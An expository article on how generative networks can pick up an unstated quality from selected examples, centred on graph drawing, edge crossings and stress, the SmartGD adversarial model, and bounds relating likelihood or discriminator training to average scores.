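# Learning an Unstated Objective from Example Outputs

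## What an unstated objective is

An unstated objective is a quality that a model's training examples share but that nobody has specified in its training. Someone might collect photographs because they are well composed and train a network to produce pictures like them, without ever defining composition. If the network's pictures are well composed, it may have learned composition, or only something that tends to go with it. This problem arises wherever people can recognise good work more easily than they can define it.

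A model of this kind is a generator: a neural network that learns a probability distribution over some sort of data, such as images, text or drawings, and then produces new items from it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to lower a single score, the loss. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on generative networks, the loss measures how far the model's distribution lies from the distribution that the examples came from. For the commonest measure of that distance, lowering the loss amounts to making the examples as probable as possible under the model. With N examples x₁ to x_N, training minimises

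loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the generator assigns to example i. Nothing in this formula refers to whether xᵢ is any good. A fine drawing and a clumsy one enter it in the same way, and a generator that gives either of them zero probability incurs an infinite loss, so this sort of training pushes the generator to cover all of its examples, weak ones included. Some generators train instead against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell examples from generated outputs. Their loss looks different, but it still rewards resemblance to the examples.

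### Imitation and explicit optimisation

Training a generator to resemble its example set, with no score for quality, is imitation. Explicit optimisation starts from a criterion, a function that scores an output, and changes the output (or the network that makes it) until the score improves. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes imitation learning from ordinary reinforcement learning by what the learner observes. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning receives rewards, numbers for how well it is doing, and learns to maximise their total, whereas an imitation learner receives only records of what an expert did.

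People often choose imitation, even though it gives up the number that defines success, because that number is hard to write down. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that in robotics an engineer has to turn preferences into a mathematical function, which the optimiser may then exploit in ways the engineer never wanted. Demonstrations avoid the need to write the function, but the preferences still have to reach the learner some other way.

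### Edge crossings and stress

Graph drawing is convenient for studying unstated objectives because some of its criteria are exact and anyone can check them by eye. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. For example, stations and the tracks between them form a graph. A layout gives every node a position on the page, so a layout of N nodes is a list of N pairs of coordinates. If the edges are straight lines, this list determines the entire drawing.

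The number of edge crossings in a layout is the number of pairs of edges that cross. *Graph Drawing via Gradient Descent, (GD)2* (Ahmed, De Luca and colleagues, 2020) cites user studies which found that fewer crossings make a graph easier to read. Finding the layout with the fewest crossings is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every graph.

Stress measures something else, the mismatch between distances on the page and distances in the graph:

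stress = Σ wᵢⱼ (‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes. Xᵢ is the position of node i, ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖ is the distance between nodes i and j on the page, and dᵢⱼ is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. The weight wᵢⱼ is usually 1/dᵢⱼ², which allows more error for nodes that are far apart in the graph. Enlarging a drawing changes its stress without changing its shape. *Size Should Not Matter* (Ahmed, Erten and colleagues, 2024) shows a graph for which a random scatter of nodes has lower stress than two reasonable layouts, only because the programs drew them at different sizes. Rescaling each drawing to the size at which its stress is lowest, before comparing them, removes this problem.

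Neither criterion is the same as what people like. *Beauty in the Eye of AI* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) cites experiments in which people had to choose between two drawings of a graph. They chose the one with fewer crossings 65% of the time and the one with lower stress 57% of the time.

Four nodes, A, B, C and D, are enough to show how the two criteria behave. Joining every pair makes six edges. With A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (1, 1) and D at (0, 1), the drawing is a square whose diagonals cross once. If C slides along its diagonal towards A, the crossing disappears once C passes the line from B to D, because C is then inside the triangle formed by the other three nodes. *Computational search of small point sets with small rectilinear crossing number* (Fabila-Monroy and López, 2014) notes that two edges cross exactly when their four endpoints form a convex quadrilateral. Leaving aside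 cases with three points on a line, four points either form a convex quadrilateral or have one point inside the triangle formed by the others, so this graph can only have one crossing or none.

| Position of C | Edge crossings | Stress, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.17 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1 | 0.18 |
| (0.51, 0.51) | 1 | 0.42 |
| (0.49, 0.49) | 0 | 0.44 |

The stress changes as C moves, but the crossing count stays the same for half the length of the diagonal and then drops between the last two rows.

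That matters because optimisation usually relies on gradients. The gradient of a score is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. For a layout X and a loss L, the step is X_new = X − ε∇L, where ε is a small number and ∇L is the gradient. With stress as the loss, this step moves the nodes. With the crossing count as the loss, the gradient is zero wherever it exists, so X_new equals X and no node moves. We can use the count to rank two finished drawings, but it gives no direction in which to move a node. Stress can't replace the count, because on this path stress falls as C moves outwards. Gradient descent on stress from the last row of the table would therefore move C back over the line and restore the crossing.

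Researchers who want few crossings have found ways around the missing gradient. Tiezzi, Ciravegna and Gori (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks for Graph Drawing*, trained a small network on 100,000 pairs of edges, each labelled with whether the edges cross. The network's output varies smoothly with the positions of the nodes, so it supplies the gradient that the count lacks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Graph Embeddings via Informed Multi-View Projections*, replace the yes-or-no test with a smooth curve that is high when two edges cross and falls quickly when they do not. They also describe a method that needs no gradient, which takes one node at a time and looks for the position that leaves the fewest crossings. It works well but is too slow on large graphs. All of these methods are explicit optimisation, including the one that learns from examples, because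 its examples were labelled for crossings and the trained network was then used to move the nodes.

### Reproducing, recovering, pursuing

Having few crossings is an unstated quality if the crossing test is left out of the procedure and affects only which drawings the generator sees. More precisely, two conditions must hold. First, the examples must score better on the criterion than comparable outputs that nobody selected. Every drawing has some number of crossings, so saying that the examples "have" the quality means little without a comparison. Second, neither the generator's loss nor its instructions may contain the criterion or a proxy for it (a measurable stand-in).

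Under the second condition, training uses only the drawings, so the reason each one was chosen has no effect. If two different criteria would have picked exactly the same drawings, both would lead to the same training run and the same generator. Attempts to infer people's values from their behaviour face a more serious form of this difficulty.

Saying that a generator has learned the quality can mean at least three things. The generator *reproduces* the quality if its outputs for new cases of a familiar kind score about as well as the examples did. It *recovers* the criterion if it obtains the scoring function itself, or one that ranks outputs in the same order, including bad outputs that resemble no example. It *pursues* the quality if it still achieves that quality when the situation has changed so much that resembling the examples is no longer enough.

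Matching the examples, knowing the criterion and being able to satisfy it are separate achievements, even for graphs with four nodes. A generator that always puts three nodes at the corners of a triangle and the fourth in the middle will always avoid crossings. If a fifth node is added and every pair is connected, any straight-line drawing has at least one crossing, and the template does not specify where to put the new node. A short program that counts crossings captures the whole criterion, for any drawing of any graph, but cannot produce a drawing. Counting crossings is easy and finding a good layout is hard, so most of the work of pursuing a criterion remains even after it has been fully recovered.

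Robotics has separate methods for two of these aims. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* distinguishes behaviour cloning, which learns what to do in each state directly from demonstrations, from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from the same demonstrations. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines its subject as learning to act by observing and imitating proficient agents, but acknowledges that this definition is vague in practice, because users may also want the learner to surpass the expert or adapt to constraints the expert never faced.

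Suppose an apprentice joiner learns to cut dovetails, the joints in which wedge-shaped tails on one board lock between pins on another, by copying the drawers in his master's shop. The master cuts sound joints but could not write down a rule for them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends imitation for situations like this, where experts can demonstrate a behaviour but cannot put it into a program. After a year the apprentice's joints hold, so he has reproduced the quality, but he cannot explain why they hold. He also copies, just as carefully, the thin line that his master scribes across the boards as a guide, though it adds nothing to the strength of the finished joint.

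Suppose a joiner who learned to cut dovetails in oak has to work in pine. Softwood compresses more easily, so joiners usually give the tails a wider flare to keep them from pulling through. If he cuts the same angle he used in oak, he was copying a shape. If he cuts a test piece, sees it slip and widens the flare, he is pursuing a strong joint, even though he may be no better able than before to explain what makes it strong. An engineer who can calculate the forces in the joint but has never used a chisel knows the criterion but hasn't learned to cut a joint that meets it.

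The case also shows that how much a situation must change before it counts as new is partly a matter of judgement. Pine is similar enough to oak that some joints cut at the old angle would still hold. The claim that a generator pursues a quality is stronger when the generator has coped with a larger change.

### Where the objective enters

A generator with an unstated quality was never told what to aim for. An objective may still have guided the process that produced it, because somebody chose the examples, and the objective enters through that choice.

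In graph drawing, the choice of examples can be entirely mechanical. In *SmartGD*, Wang, Yen and colleagues (2022) took 10,000 training graphs, had seven existing methods draw each one, and kept the drawing with the fewest crossings. A program therefore applied the criterion to about 70,000 drawings before the generator was trained on any of them. A network trained only to imitate the selected drawings then drew unfamiliar graphs with few crossings. Picking one drawing out of seven conveys at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information, which makes up to 28,000 bits over the whole set. That is a lot of information, though none of it passes through the loss. When two drawings tied on crossings, Wang and colleagues kept the one with lower stress, so the examples also reflected a second criterion.

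People can select outputs without being given a formula. Zhang and colleagues showed 27 participants eight drawings of the same graph at a time, across 11,531 graphs, and asked them only to "select one drawing you like the most". The instruction deliberately left out edge crossings and every other standard criterion. Pairs of participants agreed on 38% of the graphs they had in common, compared with about 11.5% expected between a participant and a random chooser. The choices therefore reflect a loosely shared taste, and part of the disagreement comes from layouts that look nearly alike. When asked afterwards for their reasons, participants often mentioned symmetry and the absence of crossings.

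An example set built from people's choices would reflect an objective that nobody has ever written down. That objective would also be harder to assess. When a mechanical procedure selects the examples, a researcher can count the crossings in the generator's drawings and compare. If people select them, the researcher has no function to run and must ask more people, who will disagree with one another. Zhang and colleagues note that generators of this type had so far learned only from machine-made selections.

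The selection is harder to see in the joiner's shop because it happened before the apprentice arrived. The master burned his failed joints, so the apprentice has only ever copied from intact drawers.

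## Fewer edge crossings from example drawings alone

Wang, Yen and colleagues built SmartGD to reduce quantities such as the number of crossings, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly. They were not studying unstated objectives, and the full system uses its criterion throughout training. The network that learned from the selected drawings alone came from an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove part of a system to see what it contributed. Even without the criterion, this network produced fewer crossings than most existing methods.

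### Copying one drawing or a whole collection

In *DeepDrawing*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) had already trained a neural network to imitate layout programs, using graphs of 20 to 50 nodes drawn in four layouts. Two were regular patterns, grids and stars. The other two came from general-purpose programs: ForceAtlas2, which pulls connected nodes together and pushes all nodes apart, and PivotMDS, which quickly approximates the distances in the graph. They defined a drawing "style" as the visual properties that the training drawings share, and listed edge crossings among them. The idea that a network might learn to avoid crossings from examples therefore dates from the start of this line of work. But they aimed to reproduce each program's drawings, so they judged the network by how closely it copied them.

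Their loss was the Procrustes statistic. It shifts, turns and rescales the network's drawing to fit the example drawing of the same graph as closely as possible, then measures how far apart the corresponding nodes still are. The statistic ranges from 0 for identical shapes to 1 for the worst possible match. Tiezzi and colleagues used the same loss to imitate two more programs on a standard collection of graphs. Their best network scored 0.057 on spectral layouts, which place nodes using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, and 0.186 on Kamada–Kawai layouts, which minimise stress. The spectral layouts may have been easier to copy because the network received closely related eigenvectors as input.

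This kind of loss trains the network to reproduce one particular drawing of each graph. Suppose a graph has two quite different drawings without crossings, and the example set contains only one of them. A network that produces the other gets a high Procrustes loss, even though nothing is wrong with its drawing.

The crossing predictor of Tiezzi and colleagues avoids this problem because it needs no target drawing. It correctly classified 97% of 50,000 new pairs of edges. The researchers used its output as the loss for a second network, which learned to draw graphs in a single pass. They presented the results as drawings of three test graphs, in which the edges tend to avoid one another, rather than as crossing counts. SmartGD also uses no target for each node, but its loss contains no crossing predictor.

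### The generator and the discriminator

SmartGD trains two networks together. The generator receives a graph and outputs a position for every node. The discriminator receives a drawing and outputs a single number, which Wang, Yen and colleagues call a goodness score. Both are graph neural networks. In each layer, every node updates a short list of numbers using those of its neighbours, so after many layers a node's numbers reflect much of the graph around it. The generator has 31 layers and starts from a rough PivotMDS drawing. The discriminator has nine and averages over all nodes to get its score.

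Before the discriminator scores a drawing, SmartGD centres it, rotates it so that its direction of greatest spread is horizontal, and rescales it to the size that minimizes its stress. Otherwise the discriminator could tell examples from generated drawings by size or orientation, which have nothing to do with quality. Training therefore uses stress, but only to set the scale, which doesn't affect crossings.

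Let Rᵢ be the example drawing of graph i, Fᵢ the generator's drawing of the same graph, and D(X) the score of a drawing X. For a batch of m graphs, the two losses are

discriminator loss = −(1/m) Σ ln σ(D(Rᵢ) − D(Fᵢ))

generator loss = −(1/m) Σ ln σ(D(Fᵢ) − D(Rᵢ))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the discriminator scores an example two points above the generated drawing of the same graph, σ(2) is about 0.88. The discriminator's loss for that pair is then 0.13 and the generator's is 2.13. When the two scores are equal, both losses are 0.69. The two networks take turns: the discriminator changes its parameters to widen the gap between examples and generated drawings, and the generator changes its own to close or reverse it.

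Neither formula has a term for crossings. But the discriminator's score varies smoothly with node positions, so unlike the crossing count, it has a useful gradient. If generated drawings have more crossings than the examples, a discriminator that responds to crossings can distinguish them, and its gradient will then tend to move nodes in ways that remove crossings.

The discriminator appears to need a larger network than the generator. It has about 1.15 million parameters, and the generator has only 84,200. Wang, Yen and colleagues found that changing the generator's size made little difference, but the discriminator's size affected the quality of the drawings. They suggest this is because the discriminator's scores have to reflect how much more likely a drawing is among the examples than among the generator's outputs, and a small network cannot easily learn to do this.

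### Swapping in better drawings

The full version of SmartGD adds a step called self-challenging. During training, the generator redraws each graph, and a program counts the crossings in the new drawing and in the current example. The drawing with fewer crossings becomes the example for that graph. As the generator improves, some of its own drawings enter the example set, so it has to match better examples.

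Even here, neither loss includes the criterion, because it is only used to rank two finished drawings. The method is therefore suitable for any criterion a program can compute, including some that have no good smooth substitute.

Self-challenging is still explicit optimisation, because the criterion is used throughout training to select what the generator learns from. It differs from imitating a selected set mostly in repeating the selection. When the crossing test runs only once, before training, the generator imitates whatever passed. Running the test repeatedly, with the generator's own drawings among the candidates, can keep reducing crossings below anything in the original set.

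Wang, Yen and colleagues also got better drawings when they replaced an example as soon as a better one appeared, rather than at the end of a pass through the data. They suspect that waiting misleads the discriminator, which for the rest of the pass learns to give higher scores to drawings that the generator has already improved on.

### Where the low-crossing examples came from

The graphs come from the Rome collection, a standard benchmark of 11,534 graphs with 10 to 100 nodes. Wang, Yen and colleagues split it at random into 10,000 graphs for training, 534 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

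None of the seven methods that produced the drawings is designed to avoid crossings. Three balance attraction along edges against repulsion between nodes, two minimise stress, and the other two are the spectral and PivotMDS methods. All seven still produce some drawings with few crossings, and these make up the low-crossing set. ForceAtlas2 produced 67.83% of that set, the stress-minimising program neato 14.01%, and Kamada–Kawai 8.08%. The other four methods together produced about a tenth.

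Choosing the examples by stress instead gave an almost entirely different set from the same graphs and seven programs. Neato and Kamada–Kawai supplied 99.98% of the examples in this set, and ForceAtlas2 supplied none.

ForceAtlas2 dominates the low-crossing set and produces fewer crossings than the other six methods. A network that imitates the set might therefore learn to draw like ForceAtlas2 and gain nothing from the selection itself. To test this, we need to know how a network performs when it imitates ForceAtlas2 alone.

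### With and without the criterion

Wang, Yen and colleagues compare methods by symmetric percent change. *Visualizing High-Dimensional Graph Embeddings via Informed Multi-View Projections* gives the formula:

SPC = (1/m) Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / max(|Aᵢ|, |Bᵢ|)

Aᵢ is the number of crossings (or any other score) that the method of interest produces on graph i, Bᵢ is the rival's number, and m is the number of graphs. When lower scores are better, a negative value means the method of interest did better. If that method leaves 10 crossings and its rival leaves 20, the change is −50%. If the numbers are swapped, the change is +50%, whereas an ordinary percentage change would be +100%. The measure always lies between −100% and +100%. It also weights every graph equally, so a drop from two crossings to one counts as much as a drop from 200 to 100. Wang, Yen and colleagues warn that it can mislead when the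 values are very large or very small, so they also report plain averages.

The strongest rival was (GD)², the gradient-descent method of Ahmed and colleagues, set to reduce stress and crossings together. These are the results for the four main ways of training SmartGD on crossings:

| Starting examples | Criterion used during training | Crossings on the test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of seven methods | No | 17.95 points worse against the strongest rival than with the criterion, but still fewer than most rivals |
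| ForceAtlas2 only | No | 1.41% more than ForceAtlas2 |
| Best of seven methods | Yes | Fewer than every rival, by 3.31% against the strongest |
| None | Yes | Fewer than every rival except the strongest |

The network that imitated ForceAtlas2 alone matched ForceAtlas2 or did slightly worse. The network that imitated the selected set did better. Wang, Yen and colleagues state that it could outperform each of the methods its examples came from, and suggest that it combined the strengths of several of them. Since ForceAtlas2 was one of those methods, copying its style cannot explain the whole result, and the selection must have contributed.

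A generator trained on drawings picked at random from the seven methods would have been a better control, because ForceAtlas2's drawings differ from the selected set in variety as well as in number of crossings.

With the criterion, SmartGD led its strongest rival, (GD)², by 3.31%. Removing the criterion worsened the result by 17.95 points, turning that lead into a deficit of about 14.6%, so on the typical test graph the network trained by imitation alone drew noticeably more crossings than (GD)². It still led most of the other methods, because the full version had led every one of them by at least 26%.

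Wang, Yen and colleagues repeated the training of a related model, which was trained to improve the angles at which edges cross, on ten different splits of the data. Its average lead over ForceAtlas2 was 35.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.65 points. If the models trained on crossings vary about as much, a gap of 1.41% is hardly distinguishable from zero, but a gap of 17.95 points is far too large to be explained by the choice of split.

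Stress showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Removing the criterion worsened the result against the strongest rival by 4.74 points, and a network that imitated only neato did 1.90% worse than neato. The loss was probably smaller because the two programs that produced the stress examples already minimise stress directly, which left less for repeated swapping to improve.

When Wang, Yen and colleagues gave the criterion back to the network that had started from ForceAtlas2's drawings, its result improved by 9.19 points, to roughly 7.8% fewer crossings than ForceAtlas2. The version that started from the selected set and also used the criterion had 28.3% fewer, so good starting examples still mattered when the network could keep replacing them. The network with no starting examples complicates this, because its first examples were its own untrained drawings and it still outperformed all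 but one of the rivals.

Wang, Yen and colleagues concluded from the imitation results that the network can learn an implicit preference from a collection of drawings. They also concluded that it might learn to draw what people like if people selected the examples, but left that to future work. Imitation without self-challenging would be the version to use there, because no program could decide whether a new drawing should replace an old one.

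### What fewer crossings cost

Two drawings with equally few crossings can differ greatly in other ways. Wang, Yen and colleagues trained the full version of SmartGD, including self-challenging, on different criteria. The results are averages over the 1,000 test graphs.

| Criterion | Mean crossings | Mean stress |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 29.9 | 240 |
| Crossings | 17.8 | 458 |
| Crossing angle | 16.6 | 471 |
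| Stress and crossings | 25.7 | 243 |
| Seven criteria combined | 26.2 | 250 |

Compared with training on stress, training on crossings produced about 40% fewer crossings but nearly doubled the stress. Edge lengths also became much less even, and nodes crowded together more. Some of this probably came from the examples, because ForceAtlas2's drawings already have high stress, about 366 on average, though the trained network's stress was well above that. (GD)² averaged 18.1 crossings at a stress of 352, so SmartGD produced slightly fewer crossings but distorted distances considerably more.

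Wang, Yen and colleagues also noticed that the network tends to bundle edges. Two edges that run almost on top of each other do not cross, so bundling can lower the crossing count, but a reader will struggle to tell them apart. The network trained by imitation alone also bundled edges. Its training did not use a crossing count, so bundling can arise from learning to resemble low-crossing drawings as well as from direct optimisation. The observation comes from looking at the drawings, and it does not show whether the examples were already bundled or the generator exaggerated a slight tendency in them.

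Combining criteria limited the damage, though the outcome depended largely on the weights. The score for stress and crossings together was the stress plus 0.2 times the number of crossings. Stress averaged 243 and crossings averaged 25.7, so crossings contributed about 5 to a total of about 248. The example set therefore shifted toward neato and Kamada–Kawai, which supplied almost 99% of it, and most of the reduction in crossings disappeared.

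The row for crossing angle is odd because the network trained on that criterion produced fewer crossings than the network trained to reduce crossings. The criterion penalises shallow crossings, which are harder to follow than crossings at close to a right angle. Across the methods tested, the angle score rises roughly in step with the number of crossings, so a drawing can improve its score by removing crossings instead of widening their angles. An observer who saw only the crossing-angle network's drawings could easily conclude that it was trained to reduce crossings.

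Crossing angle is also the criterion on which (GD)², the usual alternative to SmartGD, failed most clearly. (GD)² needs a smooth substitute for any criterion that lacks a usable gradient, and its designers had written the one for crossing angles by hand. On the test graphs, (GD)² had a mean angle score of 513.7 (lower is better), compared with 7.7 for SmartGD and 23.8 for PivotMDS, which ignores crossing angles. The (GD)² drawings averaged 870 crossings per graph, and still averaged 317 when Wang, Yen and colleagues added stress to the objective.

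Minimising the substitute therefore produced many more crossings than ignoring crossings would have. A function that only straightens existing crossings does nothing to prevent new ones, which would fit the enormous counts. Unsuitable settings are another possible cause, since Wang, Yen and colleagues ran the rival methods with default or recommended parameters. The same method did nearly as well as SmartGD on stress and crossings, so the failure does not extend to every smooth substitute. The method took about two minutes per graph, compared with 0.19 seconds for the trained SmartGD generator on an ordinary processor.

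### Later tests

Brand, Förster and colleagues (2025) compared the released SmartGD model, trained to minimise crossings, with their own reinforcement-learning method, which treats a drawing as a single-player puzzle. The program starts from a Kamada–Kawai layout on a grid and considers four nodes whose edges have many crossings. At each step, a neural network chooses one of the four nodes and moves it in one of eight directions by one of six distances, from 1 to 32 grid steps. The reward is the number of crossings the move removes, with a small penalty for moves that change nothing and a bonus for beating the best drawing so far. The network learned from five million such moves. The method explicitly optimises the crossing count, although the network never needs its gradient.

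They removed planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossings, and nodes with only one edge, which can always be placed without adding a crossing. On the remaining Rome test graphs, SmartGD averaged 22.5 crossings, compared with 36.1 for Kamada–Kawai and 21.1 for the reinforcement-learning method. Two slower methods that search for good positions geometrically did best. Edge Insertion, which adds edges one at a time, averaged 17.0, and Vertex Movement, the node-by-node search described earlier, averaged 18.5.

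SmartGD's figure may overstate its performance, because Wang, Yen and colleagues trained it on 10,000 of the 11,534 Rome graphs, probably including most of these test graphs. But SmartGD was much faster, taking less than 0.2 seconds for a typical graph, compared with about 21 seconds for the reinforcement-learning method.

For most of these graphs, mathematicians know the smallest possible number of crossings when edges may curve. Straight-line drawings can match this minimum but never beat it. The minimum averages 8.0 crossings, compared with 18.0 for SmartGD and 12.9 for Edge Insertion on the same graphs. SmartGD reached the minimum on 2.9% of them and Edge Insertion on 26%, so SmartGD's drawings usually had many more crossings than the best available ones, even though its training included the crossing criterion.

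The ranking changed on another kind of random graph, in which a few nodes have very many connections. SmartGD had learned to produce fewer crossings than Kamada–Kawai on the Rome graphs, but here it averaged slightly more, 1,924 compared with 1,817. The reinforcement-learning method, whose training included graphs of this kind, still produced fewer than Kamada–Kawai, averaging 1,618.

The limit was clearer on larger graphs. *Visualizing High-Dimensional Graph Embeddings via Informed Multi-View Projections*, which shares an author with SmartGD, tested SmartGD on 14 graphs with 115 to 4,941 nodes. SmartGD's crossings were 70% worse than neato's by symmetric percent change, which on a single graph would mean more than three times as many crossings. This measure is capped at 100%, so it understates the worst cases. On a map of the US power grid, SmartGD drew 201,292 crossings and neato 12,364.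 On a mesh shaped like a Möbius strip, the counts were 10,704 and 72. Wang, Yen and colleagues had warned that good results on large graphs were not guaranteed, although they judged several of SmartGD's large drawings reasonable by eye.

On small graphs, SmartGD's advantage was smaller in the same comparison than in the original study. SmartGD had only 3.9% fewer crossings than neato over the whole Rome collection, whereas Wang, Yen and colleagues reported 41% fewer on their test graphs. Brand and colleagues' results are closer to the original, at least if we compare SmartGD with Kamada–Kawai, which minimises stress as neato does. The averaging formula cannot explain the gap between 3.9% and 41%, since both figures were calculated with it. Differences in the SmartGD model or in the version of neato might explain it, but the size of SmartGD's advantage over neato will remain uncertain until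 somebody reruns the programs side by side.

The paper's own method, DataFly, places the nodes in ten dimensions and then searches for the two-dimensional view with the fewest crossings, using a smooth substitute for the crossing test. It adjusts only the 20 numbers that define the view, so it can handle graphs with thousands of nodes. Its drawings had 27% fewer crossings than neato's on the Rome graphs and 23% fewer on the 14 larger ones. Because DataFly optimises each graph separately, it can apply the criterion to new kinds of graph, whereas SmartGD's generator has to rely on what it learned in training.

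Both later studies tested versions of SmartGD trained to minimise crossings, so neither directly measures how well imitation alone works on new kinds of graph. There is little reason to expect it to work better. A generator that has only imitated drawings of graphs with up to 100 nodes has no examples of good drawings of 5,000-node graphs, and no crossing count to use in correcting its own.

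## Why imitation carries over qualities nobody specified

Few crossings can pass from the examples to a generator because similar collections of drawings have similar averages, whether or not anyone counts the crossings. Written out, the argument is:

1. The examples score well on the criterion.
2. Training brings the distribution of the generator's outputs close to the distribution of the examples.
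3. Any criterion has a similar average under two distributions that are close.
4. So the generator's outputs score well too.

Nothing in the argument is specific to crossings, so it applies equally to symmetry, spelling or a property that nobody has noticed. Its weak point is the word "close", because training often does not achieve the kind of closeness that guarantees similar averages.

### From closeness to average score

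Let P be the distribution of the examples and Q the distribution of the generator's outputs. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets of outputs A

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. It is also the share of P's probability that would have to move to turn P into Q. The average score changes most if all of that probability moves from the lowest-scoring outputs to the highest-scoring ones, so

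|average score under P − average score under Q| ≤ R × TV(P, Q)

where R is the range of the score, its highest value minus its lowest.

Likelihood training works on a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

With enough examples, the usual training loss, the average of −log p(xᵢ), equals this KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the generator. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the divergence, which in turn lowers the upper bound that Pinsker's inequality places on the total variation distance, TV ≤ √(KL/2).

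Suppose crossing counts range from 0 to 60 and training reaches a divergence of 0.02. The total variation distance is then at most √0.01 = 0.1, so the average number of crossings can differ by at most 60 × 0.1 = 6.

If selection had lowered the average from 30 crossings to 18, a bound of six crossings would still allow a generator trained on the selected drawings to average 24. A control generator trained in the same way on unselected drawings could also average 24, so the bound is compatible with selection having no effect on the generator's output. The divergence would have to fall below 0.0006 to guarantee a difference of at most one crossing.

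Real generators may not achieve a divergence as low as 0.02. A layout of 50 nodes has 100 coordinates, and the divergence adds up over them. An error of 0.02 per coordinate makes a total of 2, for which Pinsker's inequality only gives a distance of at most 1, and that is true of any two distributions. The bound doesn't help with a generator like SmartGD's either, which returns one drawing per graph and learned from one example per graph. Moving a single node slightly makes a different drawing, so the total variation distance is 1 even if every crossing stays the same. Total variation alone therefore can't explain why imitation worked for SmartGD. The generator's errors must mostly have been of a kind that adds few crossings.

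A less strict way to compare P and Q is to fix a family of scoring functions and find the largest difference between P and Q in any function's average score. If the criterion belongs to the family, its average differs by at most that amount. The family of all functions with values between 0 and 1 gives total variation again. The Wasserstein distance uses only functions that give any two outputs scores differing by no more than the distance between those outputs.

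The crossing count isn't such a function. Suppose that, in the four-node drawing from earlier, every example has C at (0.49, 0.49) but the generator always puts it at (0.51, 0.51). The Wasserstein distance is less than 0.03, but every generated drawing has a crossing and no example does. Small errors like this can break exact rules, and diffusion models do break some of these rules.

The premise about the examples is less of a problem, at least when a program can score them. If the 10,000 examples are independent and the range is 60, then 19 times out of 20 their average is within about 0.8 crossings of the average for the process that produced them. But the premise is only about the average, so individual examples may still be poor.

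### What likelihood training penalises

Likelihood training scores a generator on the probability it gives to the examples, not on the drawings it produces. It penalises bad outputs only indirectly, because probability given to them is no longer available for the examples. If a generator matches its examples perfectly except that a tenth of its outputs are rubbish, every example becomes 10% less probable and the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If the generator instead produces only good drawings but makes a tenth of the examples a thousand times too rare, the loss rises by about 0.60. That is nearly as much as the 0.69 rise from making half of all outputs rubbish.

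*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (Li and Malik, 2018) describes the same asymmetry in terms of precision, which is how plausible the outputs are, and recall, which is how fully they cover the variety of the data. The loss rises so sharply when any example gets a near-zero probability that a model almost has to have high recall, but it can still score well with low precision. For a drawing with 100 coordinates, making half of all outputs rubbish adds less than 0.007 per coordinate to the loss, which an improvement elsewhere could easily offset.

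The bound is tighter for a yes-or-no quality that every example has. If a fraction ε of the generator's outputs lack the quality, the divergence is at least −ln(1 − ε), so ε can't exceed 1 − e^(−KL). With a divergence of 0.02, no more than 2% of outputs can lack the quality, whereas Pinsker's inequality would allow 10%. For this reason, good spelling in a carefully edited text may carry over more reliably than a low average.

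How small the divergence gets depends on the network. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes that some architectures struggle with sharp discontinuities and with distributions made of separate pieces. For example, if a node belongs on either side of an edge but never on it, a generator that varies smoothly between the two positions will sometimes put the node on the edge.

Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018), in *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, looked for a network that had learned all of its examples and nothing else. They trained 187 autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on 60,000 handwritten digits. They then tested the networks on new digits and on handwritten mathematical symbols, counting an image as accepted if the network could reconstruct it closely. One network accepted 99.5% of the digits but also about 30% of the symbols.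 Another rejected 95% of the symbols but accepted only about 60% of the digits. The best compromise accepted 95% of the digits and about 10% of the symbols.

These networks were small and trained to minimise reconstruction error rather than likelihood, and the percentages depend on how close a reconstruction has to be. Still, a whole family of models failed to reconstruct a simple set of examples without also reconstructing images that don't belong in it.

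### What a discriminator penalises

In adversarial training, a discriminator judges the generator's outputs. If the discriminator were perfect, the original adversarial loss would measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution of examples, P, and the distribution of generated outputs, Q. This divergence averages the KL divergences of P and Q from an equal mixture of the two. The more common variant of the loss behaves more like KL(Q‖P). Li and Malik explain that this heavily penalises outputs that are improbable among the examples but only mildly penalises missing some of the examples. A generator can therefore leave out whole types of example. That may be a good trade-off when the goal is to carry over an unstated quality, because a generator can make good drawings without making every kind of good drawing.

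These results assume a perfect discriminator and unlimited examples. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a finite set of examples and any continuous generator's distribution is ln 2, its maximum, so actual adversarial training must be reducing something else.

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) identified that quantity as a distance whose scoring functions are the discriminators that a network of a given size can represent. They called it the neural net distance. The generator wins when none of these discriminators can separate its outputs from the examples.

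The generator's gradient comes entirely through the discriminator, which limits the qualities that can carry over. If every available discriminator gives two drawings the same score, replacing one with the other leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not favor either one, whatever qualities they differ in. For example, a discriminator that receives only edge lengths might still discourage crossings somewhat if drawings with few crossings tend to have particular edge lengths. But once the generated lengths matched those of the examples, the loss would not penalize any remaining crossings.

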